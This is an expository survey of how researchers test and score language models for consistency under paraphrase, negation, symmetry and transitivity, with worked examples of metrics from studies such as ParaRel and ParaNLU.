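# How language models contradict themselves under rewording, negation, symmetry and transitivity

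## What consistency is and how a language model is tested for it

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Chatbots run on such models, and people ask them about facts, law, medicine and the future. Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to logically related questions, whether or not the answers are correct. A model is inconsistent if it gives a different answer when a question is reworded, or if it accepts both a statement and its negation. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions of consistency, some of which contradict one another.

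*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two unfinished sentences about a television series, "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …". The correct completion of both is the same network. If a model completes the first with "Showtime" and the second with "NBC", at least one answer is wrong, because a series has only one original network. A reader who has never heard of *Homeland* can tell that there is an error, but not which answer is wrong.

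Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general method for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The tester needs a relation P among the inputs that a person can verify, and a relation Q that must then hold among the true answers. If the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup otherwise. Anyone could check in 2023 whether the two forecasts were consistent, although nobody could yet check whether either was correct. Fluri et al. also used the method to find errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights does not change who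 stands better, yet for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions the engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

One pair of contradictory answers proves that a model is inconsistent, but many consistent pairs do not prove that it is consistent everywhere or that any of its answers is true. The tester must also be right about which answers contradict each other. Elazar and colleagues do not treat a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces, and they exclude relations that allow several correct answers when they measure consistency. For example, a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece under one wording and Bulgaria under another has made no mistake.

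### How researchers put questions to a model

A left-to-right model, such as those of the GPT series, predicts each word from the words before it. It assigns a text of N words the probability

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

and it writes by choosing a next word from these predictions, adding it to the text and repeating the step. A masked model instead fills a gap from the words on both sides of it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the masked model that appears in many of the early consistency studies. They picked 15% of the word pieces in each training passage at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding text. Neither kind of training checks whether two predictions agree with each other. As Elazar and colleagues point out, nothing in the process explicitly targets consistency, so a model can acquire it only as a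 by-product of learning to predict text.

A language model can also be tested by having it fill in a blank. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA, a collection of sentences with a blank, known as cloze queries, to measure how many facts a model can reproduce. Databases store such facts as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Dante, born-in, Florence). For a relation like this, the team wrote a template by hand, "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranks the words in a fixed vocabulary by how probable each is in the blank. Petroni and colleagues say a model "knows" the fact if it predicts the missing object.

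They also noticed that results changed with the template, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. Research on consistency starts from the same observation but concludes that a single score hides a contradiction when the model answers "Florence" under one template and another city under the next.

Cloze queries are easy to vary systematically, for example by swapping a template for a paraphrase or adding a "not". *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) built a negated version of LAMA by inserting a negation by hand into each template or question. The cloze format suits masked models best because a left-to-right model cannot use words that come after the blank. According to *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020), LAMA therefore tests models such as GPT-2 only on sentences with the blank at the end.

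Chat models can be tested with ordinary questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups yes/no questions into families around a base question. The correct answer to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" is yes. The answer is also yes for a version with two negations, which asks in effect whether it is false that cats are not mammals. Adding a third negation changes the correct answer to no. The researchers checked the families by hand to confirm that each change kept or reversed the answer as intended, since a faulty reformulation would make a correct model look inconsistent.

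Much of the older work uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by showing people the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asking them to write new captions. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", the caption "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the photo (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction). The labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both report the same sinking, but the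 pair is neutral if they may report different ones. A consistency test that uses such sentences inherits this assumption, so a model that reads them as possibly describing different events can appear to break a rule.

Tests in every format follow much the same steps. In *BECEL*, a benchmark that covers several properties, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) run a model on an existing test set, change the items in a controlled way, run the model on the changed items and compare the two sets of answers. They first had to fine-tune each model, which means training it further on the task, whereas a chat model needs only a prompt.

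### The four properties

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) state four properties in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*. They write f(X) for the model's answer for a text X, f(X, Y) for its answer for a pair of texts, ¬ for "not", and an arrow for "implies".

| Property | Rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | f(X) = f(Y) if X and Y mean the same | "When does the shop close?" and "Until what time is the shop open?" get the same answer |
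| Negation | f(X) ≠ f(¬X) | A yes to "Is the shop open today?" goes with a no to "Is the shop not open today?", read literally |
| Symmetry | f(X, Y) = f(Y, X) | "Is Anna as tall as Ben?" and "Is Ben as tall as Anna?", read as questions about equal height, get the same answer |
| Transitivity | If X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z | If every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal, every spaniel is an animal |

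Semantic equivalence applies to every task, because any meaning can be worded in more than one way. Whether the other three properties apply depends on the task and sometimes on the label. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with topic classification. A sentence reporting that the footballer Son Heung-min has signed a new contract with Tottenham belongs under sport, and so does one reporting that he has not, so a model that gives both the same label is not being inconsistent.

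In NLI, the negation rule applies when the premise entails the hypothesis. Negating the hypothesis then produces a contradiction, so the label has to change. The label need not change for a neutral pair, because a caption that leaves open whether the puppies are chasing a stick also leaves open whether they are not. When the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the rule applies to pairs that do. Jang and Lukasiewicz give the example of a man who asks for six pizzas and soda, "which police delivered" in one version and "which police did not deliver" in the other. A model that called the original pair equivalent has to change its answer for the negated one. But if it wrongly called the original pair "not equivalent", its second "not equivalent" is correct, and counting the repetition as a contradiction would misdescribe the error.

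An open question can have many correct answers when it is negated. Any city except Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives the example of a model still answering "Madrid", and reports that recent models repeat the original answer to the negated question in 37 to 71% of cases on its benchmark.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests negation consistency using probabilities. It pairs descriptions of which exactly one must be true and asks a model for the probability of each in a separate request. Consistency requires the two outputs, q₀ and q₁, to satisfy q₀ + q₁ = 1. This is stricter than requiring the answer to change from yes to no. A model that gives 0.9 to one description and 0.4 to the other favours the first in both cases, but the probabilities add up to 1.3, so they cannot both be right.

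Symmetry requires that the two texts play the same role. It holds when judging whether two sentences are paraphrases or use a word in the same sense, but not in reading comprehension, where one text is a passage and the other a question about it. Entailment is not symmetric either. "Dogs are running outdoors" entails "animals are outdoors", but not the reverse, since the animals may be cows. Contradiction is symmetric, and *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) requires symmetry only for that label. Jang and colleagues reasonably extend the requirement to neutral pairs in which the hypothesis is less specific than the premise, because a vaguer sentence can hardly entail a more specific one.

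Transitivity applies to chains of entailment and of category membership, as with the spaniel. Related rules combine different labels, such as entailment and contradiction. Li and colleagues use three sentences: John is on a train to Berlin, John is traveling to Berlin, and John is having lunch in Berlin. The first entails the second and the second contradicts the third, so the first must contradict the third. An NLI model then available as an online demonstration broke this rule. Not every relation is transitive. If Anna is a friend of Ben and Ben is a friend of Carla, Anna and Carla may never have met, so a test that required transitivity here would count consistent answers as violations.

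### Accuracy, determinism and repeated samples

Li and colleagues call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and a group of predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. A tester needs only the rule to detect inconsistency, not the correct answers, so the test can use unlabelled sentences.

A model can be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a trivial baseline that ignores the subject of each query and always gives the most common object for the relation, such as the same city for everyone's birthplace. It never contradicts itself under rewording, but it is right 23.1% of the time. A fairly accurate model can also be inconsistent. Jang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that answers ten yes/no items and then the same ten with the two texts swapped. It gets eight right each time but makes its two errors on different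 items in each run, so four of the ten pairs disagree. That 40% inconsistency is the highest possible at 80% accuracy, and it would have been zero if the errors had fallen on the same two items. Accuracy therefore limits how often a model can contradict itself on such items, but finding out how often it does requires comparing the paired answers.

Determinism means always giving the same output for the same input. (Elazar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for returning several correct answers in the same order.) A deterministic model can still be inconsistent. For example, it may answer "Showtime" to one wording and "NBC" to the other every time. Most chat models are not deterministic in ordinary use, because the software draws each next word at random from the predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. These models can contradict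 themselves even on the same input, as Fluri and colleagues note.

Agreement among repeated samples measures the effect of random sampling. Novikova and colleagues distinguish studies that vary the input, for example with paraphrases, from studies that draw many outputs for a single input. They warn that a high temperature may inflate inconsistency by making the model produce words it normally wouldn't. If a tester samples each of two wordings once and the answers differ, the cause may be the wording or chance. To find out which, the tester can turn off random sampling, or draw several answers per wording and check whether answers differ more between wordings than within one. Averaging over many samples can remove chance disagreements, but not a stable difference between two wordings.

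The term "self-consistency" blurs these distinctions because it has several meanings. Fluri and colleagues use it to mean that a model's answers agree when it is given the same input repeatedly. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that it is used to mean reasoning without contradicting oneself, and Novikova and colleagues use it for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. A high score under one of these meanings does not imply a high score under another.

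All the tests described so far are forms of behavioural probing, in which the tester gives a model related inputs and compares the outputs. A hidden-state probe instead uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers train a small classifier to read a property from these activations, such as whether the sentence is true. The classifier may find that information even where the model's answer is wrong, so its success does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. Behavioural probing can show that two answers conflict, but not what inside the model produced them. However, it works on any model that accepts questions, including proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect. Slightly more than half of the papers that Novikova and colleagues reviewed tested proprietary models.

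## How violations are counted

A behavioural test produces a list of answers to related questions. Researchers score these lists in several ways, and the same answers can score well by one method and badly by another.

### Agreement among wordings

The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's answer changes when the tester rewords the question. When a question has more than two wordings, Elazar and colleagues compare the answers for every pair of wordings. A question with n wordings gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the two answers match. Suppose a tester asks a question about a television series in five wordings, and the model answers "NBC" three times and "ABC" twice. Of the 10 pairs, 3 match on NBC and 1 matches on ABC, so the agreement is 40%.

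If three of a model's five answers to a question match, a tester who requires all five to match would score the question zero, and one who measures the share of the most common answer would score it 60%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts how many different answers a model gives to a multiple-choice question and five paraphrases of it. On average, 70 to 85% of questions received the same answer in every wording. This method counts two different answers for both a three-to-two split and a four-to-one split, although pairwise agreement is 40% for the first and 60% for the second.

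Some agreement arises by chance. If a model guessed blindly between yes and no, two of its answers would match half the time. If it guessed yes 90% of the time, they would match in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among human annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A model that says yes 90% of the time would match itself in 82% of cases by chance. If it matches itself in 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. To apply the statistic to a single model, the tester treats each wording as an annotator. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) did this with five paraphrases of moral dilemmas and found a pairwise agreement of 81% but a kappa of 0.56.

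*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calculates kappa across translations of the same problem, using only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement even though they contradict each other.

Kappa is also uninformative when nearly all answers are the same. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges sorted prompts into categories, and in four collections they gave almost every prompt the same label. Kappa was near zero or slightly negative because the expected agreement was close to 1 and the formula divides by one minus that value. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement.

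### Scores that also require correct answers

Elazar and colleagues also report consistent accuracy, the share of facts for which the model gives the correct answer under every wording. Their trivial baseline scores 100% on pairwise agreement, but its consistent accuracy is no higher than its ordinary accuracy.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* follows the same principle with a measure called family consistency. A family is a base question and its four reformulations, and it passes only if the model answers all five correctly. The name is slightly misleading, because a family still fails if the model's answers are all wrong but don't contradict each other.

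Scores of this kind fall quickly as the number of wordings grows, even when errors are rare. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With two wordings the probability is 96%, and with twenty it is 67%. A model can therefore fail some families without having any particular weakness on them. The relations in Elazar and colleagues' collection have between 2 and 20 wordings, so consistent accuracy is harder to achieve on the relations with more wordings, even if the model is equally accurate on each wording.

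GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions in the reformulation test correctly. Five independent answers at that rate would give a family consistency of about 95%, but the measured figure was 60.3%. The sampling error for 350 families is ±5.1 points, far too small to explain the gap, so some reformulations must be much harder for the model than the base questions. Almost all of the failed families contain a real contradiction, since the model got the base question wrong in only 1.1% of families. This inference would fail for a model that got 30% of the base questions wrong, because it might have answered many of its failed families consistently but wrongly.

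### Global and conditional violation rates

Symmetry and transitivity are rules of the form "if L, then R", where L is a condition on some of the model's answers and R is what must then hold for the others. Li and colleagues define two rates for such rules:

global violation rate = cases that break the rule / all cases

conditional violation rate = cases that break the rule / cases that meet its condition

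Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 sentence pairs. The rule's condition holds for 300 of them, and the model breaks the rule in 180 of those. The global rate is 18% (180 of 1,000) and the conditional rate is 60% (180 of 300). Ordinary classification error is a special case of both, because a labelled example amounts to an unconditional rule that the model must give that label. Such a rule applies to every example, so the two rates are equal.

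The global rate counts a rule as satisfied wherever its condition is not met, so it makes a model look more consistent than it is when the condition rarely holds. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model broke one transitivity rule in 1.8% of all sentence triples but in 49.6% of the triples that met the condition. A model can also lower its global rate by avoiding the condition. For example, a model that labels every pair neutral never breaks a rule about contradictions. Li and colleagues warn that training on the rules without labelled examples can push a model towards this behaviour.

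The conditional rate has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show how many contradictions a model produces overall. A second model that meets the condition in only 10 of the 1,000 pairs and breaks the rule in 6 of them also has a rate of 60%, but it produces 6 contradictions, compared with 180 for the first model. Both rates are needed to tell whether a model produces few contradictions because it is consistent or because it rarely makes the kind of judgement being tested.

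The rate also depends on how the condition is worded. The symmetry rule for contradictions runs in both directions, so Li and colleagues include a pair if the model labels it a contradiction in either order. Suppose that, of the 300 pairs above, the model labels 120 a contradiction in both orders, 90 in the first order only and 90 in the second only. The conditional rate is then 180/300, or 60%. But the model labels 210 pairs a contradiction in the first order, and only 90 of those labels, or 43%, change when the sentences are swapped. Li and colleagues describe their figure of about 60% as the chance that a contradiction verdict fails after the swap, but according to their published counts, that chance is also about 43%.

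When a tester pools several rules, the combined rate can hide frequent violations of a rule that rarely applies. For example, 900 triples might meet the condition of one rule, which the model breaks in 90 of them, while 100 other triples meet the condition of a second rule, which the model breaks in 50. The pooled conditional rate is then 14%, even though the model breaks the second rule half the time.

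### Scoring rules with probabilities

All the measures so far use only the model's final answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that the flip rate misses a fall in the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.85, since the answer remains yes. Conversely, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full flip. They prefer measures that compare the two probability distributions P and Q directly, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

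JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over the answer options, and the result lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). It is about 0.02 for the first change and 0.0003 for the second, the opposite order from the flip rate.

A divergence works for paraphrases, where the two outputs should be identical, but negation and transitivity need a different measure. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for any rule that can be written with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The method, called weighted model counting, lists every combination of true and false for the statements in the rule, weights each combination by multiplying the model's probabilities, and adds up the weights of the combinations that satisfy the rule. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both a statement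 and its negation, the two combinations in which exactly one is true each have a weight of 0.09, which adds up to 0.18.

| Statement | Negation | Weight | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | no |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | no |

The model satisfies the rule with probability S = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance, so Richardson and colleagues compare S with a baseline S₀, the result when every probability is 0.5. Two of the four combinations satisfy "exactly one", so S₀ is 0.5 here. They then rescale:

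ρ = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀) = (0.18 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.64

A score of 1 means the model satisfies the rule with certainty, 0 means it does no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. Richardson and colleagues also report the share of cases in which S exceeds S₀, which they treat as a kind of accuracy.

The baseline S₀ also determines how much a tester learns from finding that a rule holds. Richardson and colleagues call this amount, −log₂ S₀ bits, the rule's informativeness. The same baseline sets the lowest possible score, which a model gets when S = 0.

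| Rule | Combinations that satisfy it | S₀ | Informativeness | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | −1 |
| If A, then B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.415 bits | −3 |
| If A and B, then C | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.193 bits | −7 |

Average scores for different rules are therefore not comparable, since a single bad case costs far more under transitivity than under negation.

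In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of …" can end in "flea" or "insect", and being a flea implies being an insect. Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, gave "flea" a probability of 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The implication fails only if "flea" is true and "insect" is false, which has a weight of 0.83 × 0.97, or 0.81. That leaves S at about 0.19 and gives a score of about −2.2. A much smaller Gemma model gave "flea" 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, and scored 0.94. Most of that score came from its low probability for "flea", since it would have scored 0.72 even with a probability of zero for "insect". Subtracting the baseline does not stop a model from satisfying a rule by giving its condition a low probability.

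The score also penalises uncertainty. A model that gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 is coherent, since the two add up to 1, but its score is only 0.04. Raising the first probability to 0.9 makes the pair incoherent, yet the score rises to 0.16. This happens because multiplying the probabilities treats the two statements as independent, although the truth of one settles the truth of the other. Richardson and colleagues defend the multiplication on the grounds that the probabilities come from separate queries and that the rule supplies the connection. But a low positive score may mean only that the model is unsure.

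### From word probabilities to event probabilities

The probabilities in these calculations are not the ones a language model produces directly. A model divides its probability among all possible next words, so if ten foods complete "For breakfast she ate …" equally well, each gets only 0.1. That does not mean the model regards each as 90% likely to be unacceptable. Richardson and colleagues therefore convert the probability p of a word into the probability of an event, namely that the word is an acceptable continuation:

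p̂ = σ(logit(p) + C)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Adding C multiplies the odds by e^C. By default, C is the entropy of the nucleus, the smallest group of most probable words whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 95%. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and e^C can be read as the effective number of plausible words. In the breakfast example, e^C is 10, so the odds of each food rise from 1/9 to 10/9, and the event probability becomes 10/19, or about 0.53.

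The conversion can change the result considerably. Richardson and colleagues tried two other choices for C, the entropy over all words and the logarithm of the number of words in the nucleus. On a test of whether a model places the same city in two countries, Gemma-3-12B beat the baseline in 23.8% of cases with the default, 44.4% with the entropy over all words and 59.4% with the logarithm. On negation, it beat the baseline in 17% to 19% of cases with all three choices, so its poor result there does not depend on the conversion.

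### What distorts the counts

Restricting the possible answers raises consistency. A masked model that can choose any word may complete "Showtime originally aired on …" with "tv", which is grammatical but doesn't name a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore let the model choose only among the known objects of each relation, such as a list of cities for birthplaces. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier and infer that consistency would be lower without the lists. Shorter lists also increase chance agreement. Two random guesses match 50% of the time with two equally likely options and 2% with fifty.

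Tests that examine a single next word have to drop items whose answer the model splits into several pieces, and which items these are depends on the model's vocabulary. Richardson and colleagues filtered the items separately for each model family, which left 514 implications for the Gemma models and 369 for the Llama and Qwen models. Differences between the families' results may therefore partly reflect different questions. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only answers that all their models represent as one piece.

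Automatic scoring can count a change of format as a change of answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with twelve prompt templates. When they scored the small model Gemma-2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring.

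Many answers can still change while the average stays stable. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on only 52% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect, which is hard to accept when correctness changed on nearly half the questions. Twelve matching outcomes is a strict requirement, though, and Fleiss' kappa for the same answers was a respectable 0.67.

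Random sampling can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variance in correctness into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to differences among wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125 from variation within them, so two thirds of the variance appears to come from the wording. But a model with a 50% chance of getting the second question right in any wording could produce the same results. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their figure for wording as an upper bound.

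Repeated runs show how much a model's answers can vary at random. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in fluency to random sampling and only 4% to the prompt. Comparing single samples would mostly have measured noise in that case, although the balance may differ for factual questions. More runs, questions and wordings reduce random error, but *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that they do not remove the effect of fixed choices such as the temperature or the scoring method. The tester has to repeat the test with different choices to see that effect.

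Even a real change of answer may have a cause other than the one being tested. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is too small to attribute to gender. Tests of logical rules have the same problem, because inserting a negation or swapping two sentences also changes the wording. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with a control, a paraphrase of the original that changes about as many words. Only a rate of answer changes above the control's is evidence that the model mishandles the negation or the swap itself.

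## Rewording that keeps the meaning

A rewording test needs sentences that should get the same answer. Strictly, two sentences are paraphrases only if each entails the other, so neither can be true while the other is false. "The company owns the brand" and "The brand belongs to the company" meet this standard, but many ordinary rewordings don't. Elazar and colleagues therefore use quasi-paraphrases, a looser category that Bhagat and Hovy introduced in 2013 for sentences with roughly the same meaning. "iCloud is developed by …" and "iCloud was developed by …" are quasi-paraphrases. One company may have created a product that another develops today, but for most products the same name completes both sentences.

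Elazar and colleagues classified 100 of their paraphrase pairs, some of which involve several changes. A synonym replaces a word in 41 pairs, and function words change in 16. Eleven pairs add or remove something irrelevant, such as "common" in "shares a common border with", and 10 change the tense.

Good paraphrases can get different answers that don't conflict, such as a city and its country. But Elazar and colleagues' scoring checks whether the answer is the same each time. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, the model BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a …-born person" with Luxembourg. The list of permitted answers evidently included at least one country, so a model that answered "Amsterdam" and then "Netherlands" could lose points without contradicting itself. "Native to" also suggests a country more strongly than "was born in"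 does, although both sentences report the same fact.

Elazar and colleagues' consistency score leaves out the seven relations with several correct answers. For these, they report only how often the answers to different wordings match, which was 52.9% of the time for BERT-large. For three wordings of a query about which country borders Albania, the model gave Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Greece and Kosovo are both correct, but a count of mismatches treats that pair the same as the two pairs that include Turkey, which is wrong.

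In judgement tasks, a shift of emphasis can change the correct answer. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, asked people to reword "You are too lazy to get out of bed", a poor reason for cancelling a job interview. The researchers accepted "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed", but rejected a version in which the person feels sick, because sickness is a good reason to cancel. They required label-preserving paraphrases, which may add small details as long as the situation and the correct answer stay the same. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" can therefore replace "The man got a discount".

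Rewording can also make a problem harder while keeping all the information. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested whether several models could work out the relative positions of places on an invented map. GPT-4o made no errors when given the coordinates of every place, but it got more than 70% of the relations wrong when given only the distance and direction from each place to the next. Both descriptions specify the same map, but the second requires adding up a long chain of steps, so the errors are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. The reasoning model o4-mini made almost no errors with either description.

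### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. They began with one pattern per relation from LAMA, added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention known subject-object pairs, and wrote further patterns themselves. Two other experts reviewed the result and discarded any pattern they could not agree on. Graduate students then judged 156 of the paraphrases and 61 pairs of unrelated patterns. Their judgements matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the unrelated pairs.

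The team filled the patterns with facts from T-REx, a collection of facts linked to Wikipedia summaries, and had masked models complete them by choosing from each relation's list of possible answers. They didn't train the models further before this test, because they wanted to see how consistent the models had become from predicting text.

| Model | Correct on the original pattern | Pairs of patterns with the same answer | Correct on every pattern |
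|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large lost nearly two fifths of its correct answers when it had to be right under every pattern. Agreement varied widely between relations, from 92% of pairs for capital cities to 44% for owners of companies and products. Even when two patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers in about a fifth of pairs.

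BERT was more consistent than RoBERTa and ALBERT, although those models do better on many other tasks. Elazar and colleagues suspect that this is because Wikipedia makes up most of BERT's training text, while the other two also learned from sources that may contradict it. They did not test this explanation, but they did compare four RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. More text did not always help. Consistency was 37.1% after one million words, about 30% after ten million and a hundred million, and 50.6% after a billion. The model trained on one million words was also the smallest and least accurate, so its lead over the next two is hardly evidence of better knowledge.

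Models were more consistent about facts they knew. BERT-large found the right answer under at least one pattern for 65.7% of the facts. Its answers agreed in 65.2% of pairs for these known facts and in 48.1% for facts it never got right (its accuracy was also 48.1%, by coincidence). A likely reason is that a learned association, such as one between a person and a city, makes the same answer more likely under every wording. Without one, the model can rely only on which answers are common and on the words of the pattern, which change with each rewording. The way the facts were divided should narrow the gap rather than create it, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to hit the right one, which puts some of its least consistent facts in the known group.

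Elazar and colleagues also examined the models' activations at the position of the blank. The activations grouped mostly by pattern rather than by subject, so sentences about Wales tended to lie apart when their wording differed. This was true even for capital cities, where BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. For all but one model, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency. They conclude that most of the distance between activations reflects features of the sentence that do not affect the answer. The analysis does not explain why a particular pair of answers disagrees.

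### Separating errors of wording from errors of reasoning

A wrong answer on a reasoning test may mean that the model cannot solve the problem, or that it would have solved it in other words. Srikanth and colleagues estimate how often the wording makes the difference. For each problem they collect several wordings and calculate θ, the share that the model gets right. They then define paraphrastic consistency, P_C, as the probability that two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong:

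P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E stands for the average over problems. Suppose a model answers 80% of all items correctly, with five wordings per problem. If it gets every wording right on four fifths of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest, P_C is 100% and none of its errors depend on wording. If it misses exactly one wording of every problem, P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the lowest possible value at that accuracy.

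The average of θ(1 − θ) is also the part of the variance in correctness that Romanou and colleagues attribute to wording. Dividing this average by the total variance, which is A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A, gives wording's share of the variance, which is 0% for the first model in the example and 100% for the second.

Srikanth and colleagues had people write 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems for their dataset, ParaNLU. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the model must decide whether "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it more or less likely that she is getting a strike.

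RoBERTa models fine-tuned on these tasks answered 78 to 88% of the paraphrases correctly and had a P_C of 86 to 92%, after a correction for the deliberate mix of easy and hard problems. These figures imply that wording accounts for 37 to 45% of the variance in correctness, and that a model had a 29 to 37% chance of correctly answering a reworded version of a problem it got wrong. The estimate for wording may be somewhat high, because a label-preserving paraphrase can add details that make a problem easier or harder.

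Some models might be inconsistent because they rely on giveaway words that a paraphrase removes. To check this, Srikanth and colleagues trained a model that saw only the sentence to be paraphrased. The problems it got wrong probably had no giveaway words, yet the model that saw the whole problem had a P_C of 84 to 94% on them, about the same as on the others.

Training on a larger amount of general text made the models both more accurate and more consistent, while more training on the task itself raised accuracy but lowered consistency. Models that had seen at most 5% of the task's examples gave every problem the same label, so they were perfectly consistent but right about half the time.

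On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by other language models than on those written by people, which differed more from the originals in words and structure. Most newer tests use automatic paraphrases, so they may underestimate how much wording matters for real users.

### Prompt format

A prompt's format, such as its line breaks, punctuation and answer-option labels, can change while the wording of the question stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. A change that large would be far larger than most effects of paraphrasing, but some of it may come from how the tester reads the answers, as in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

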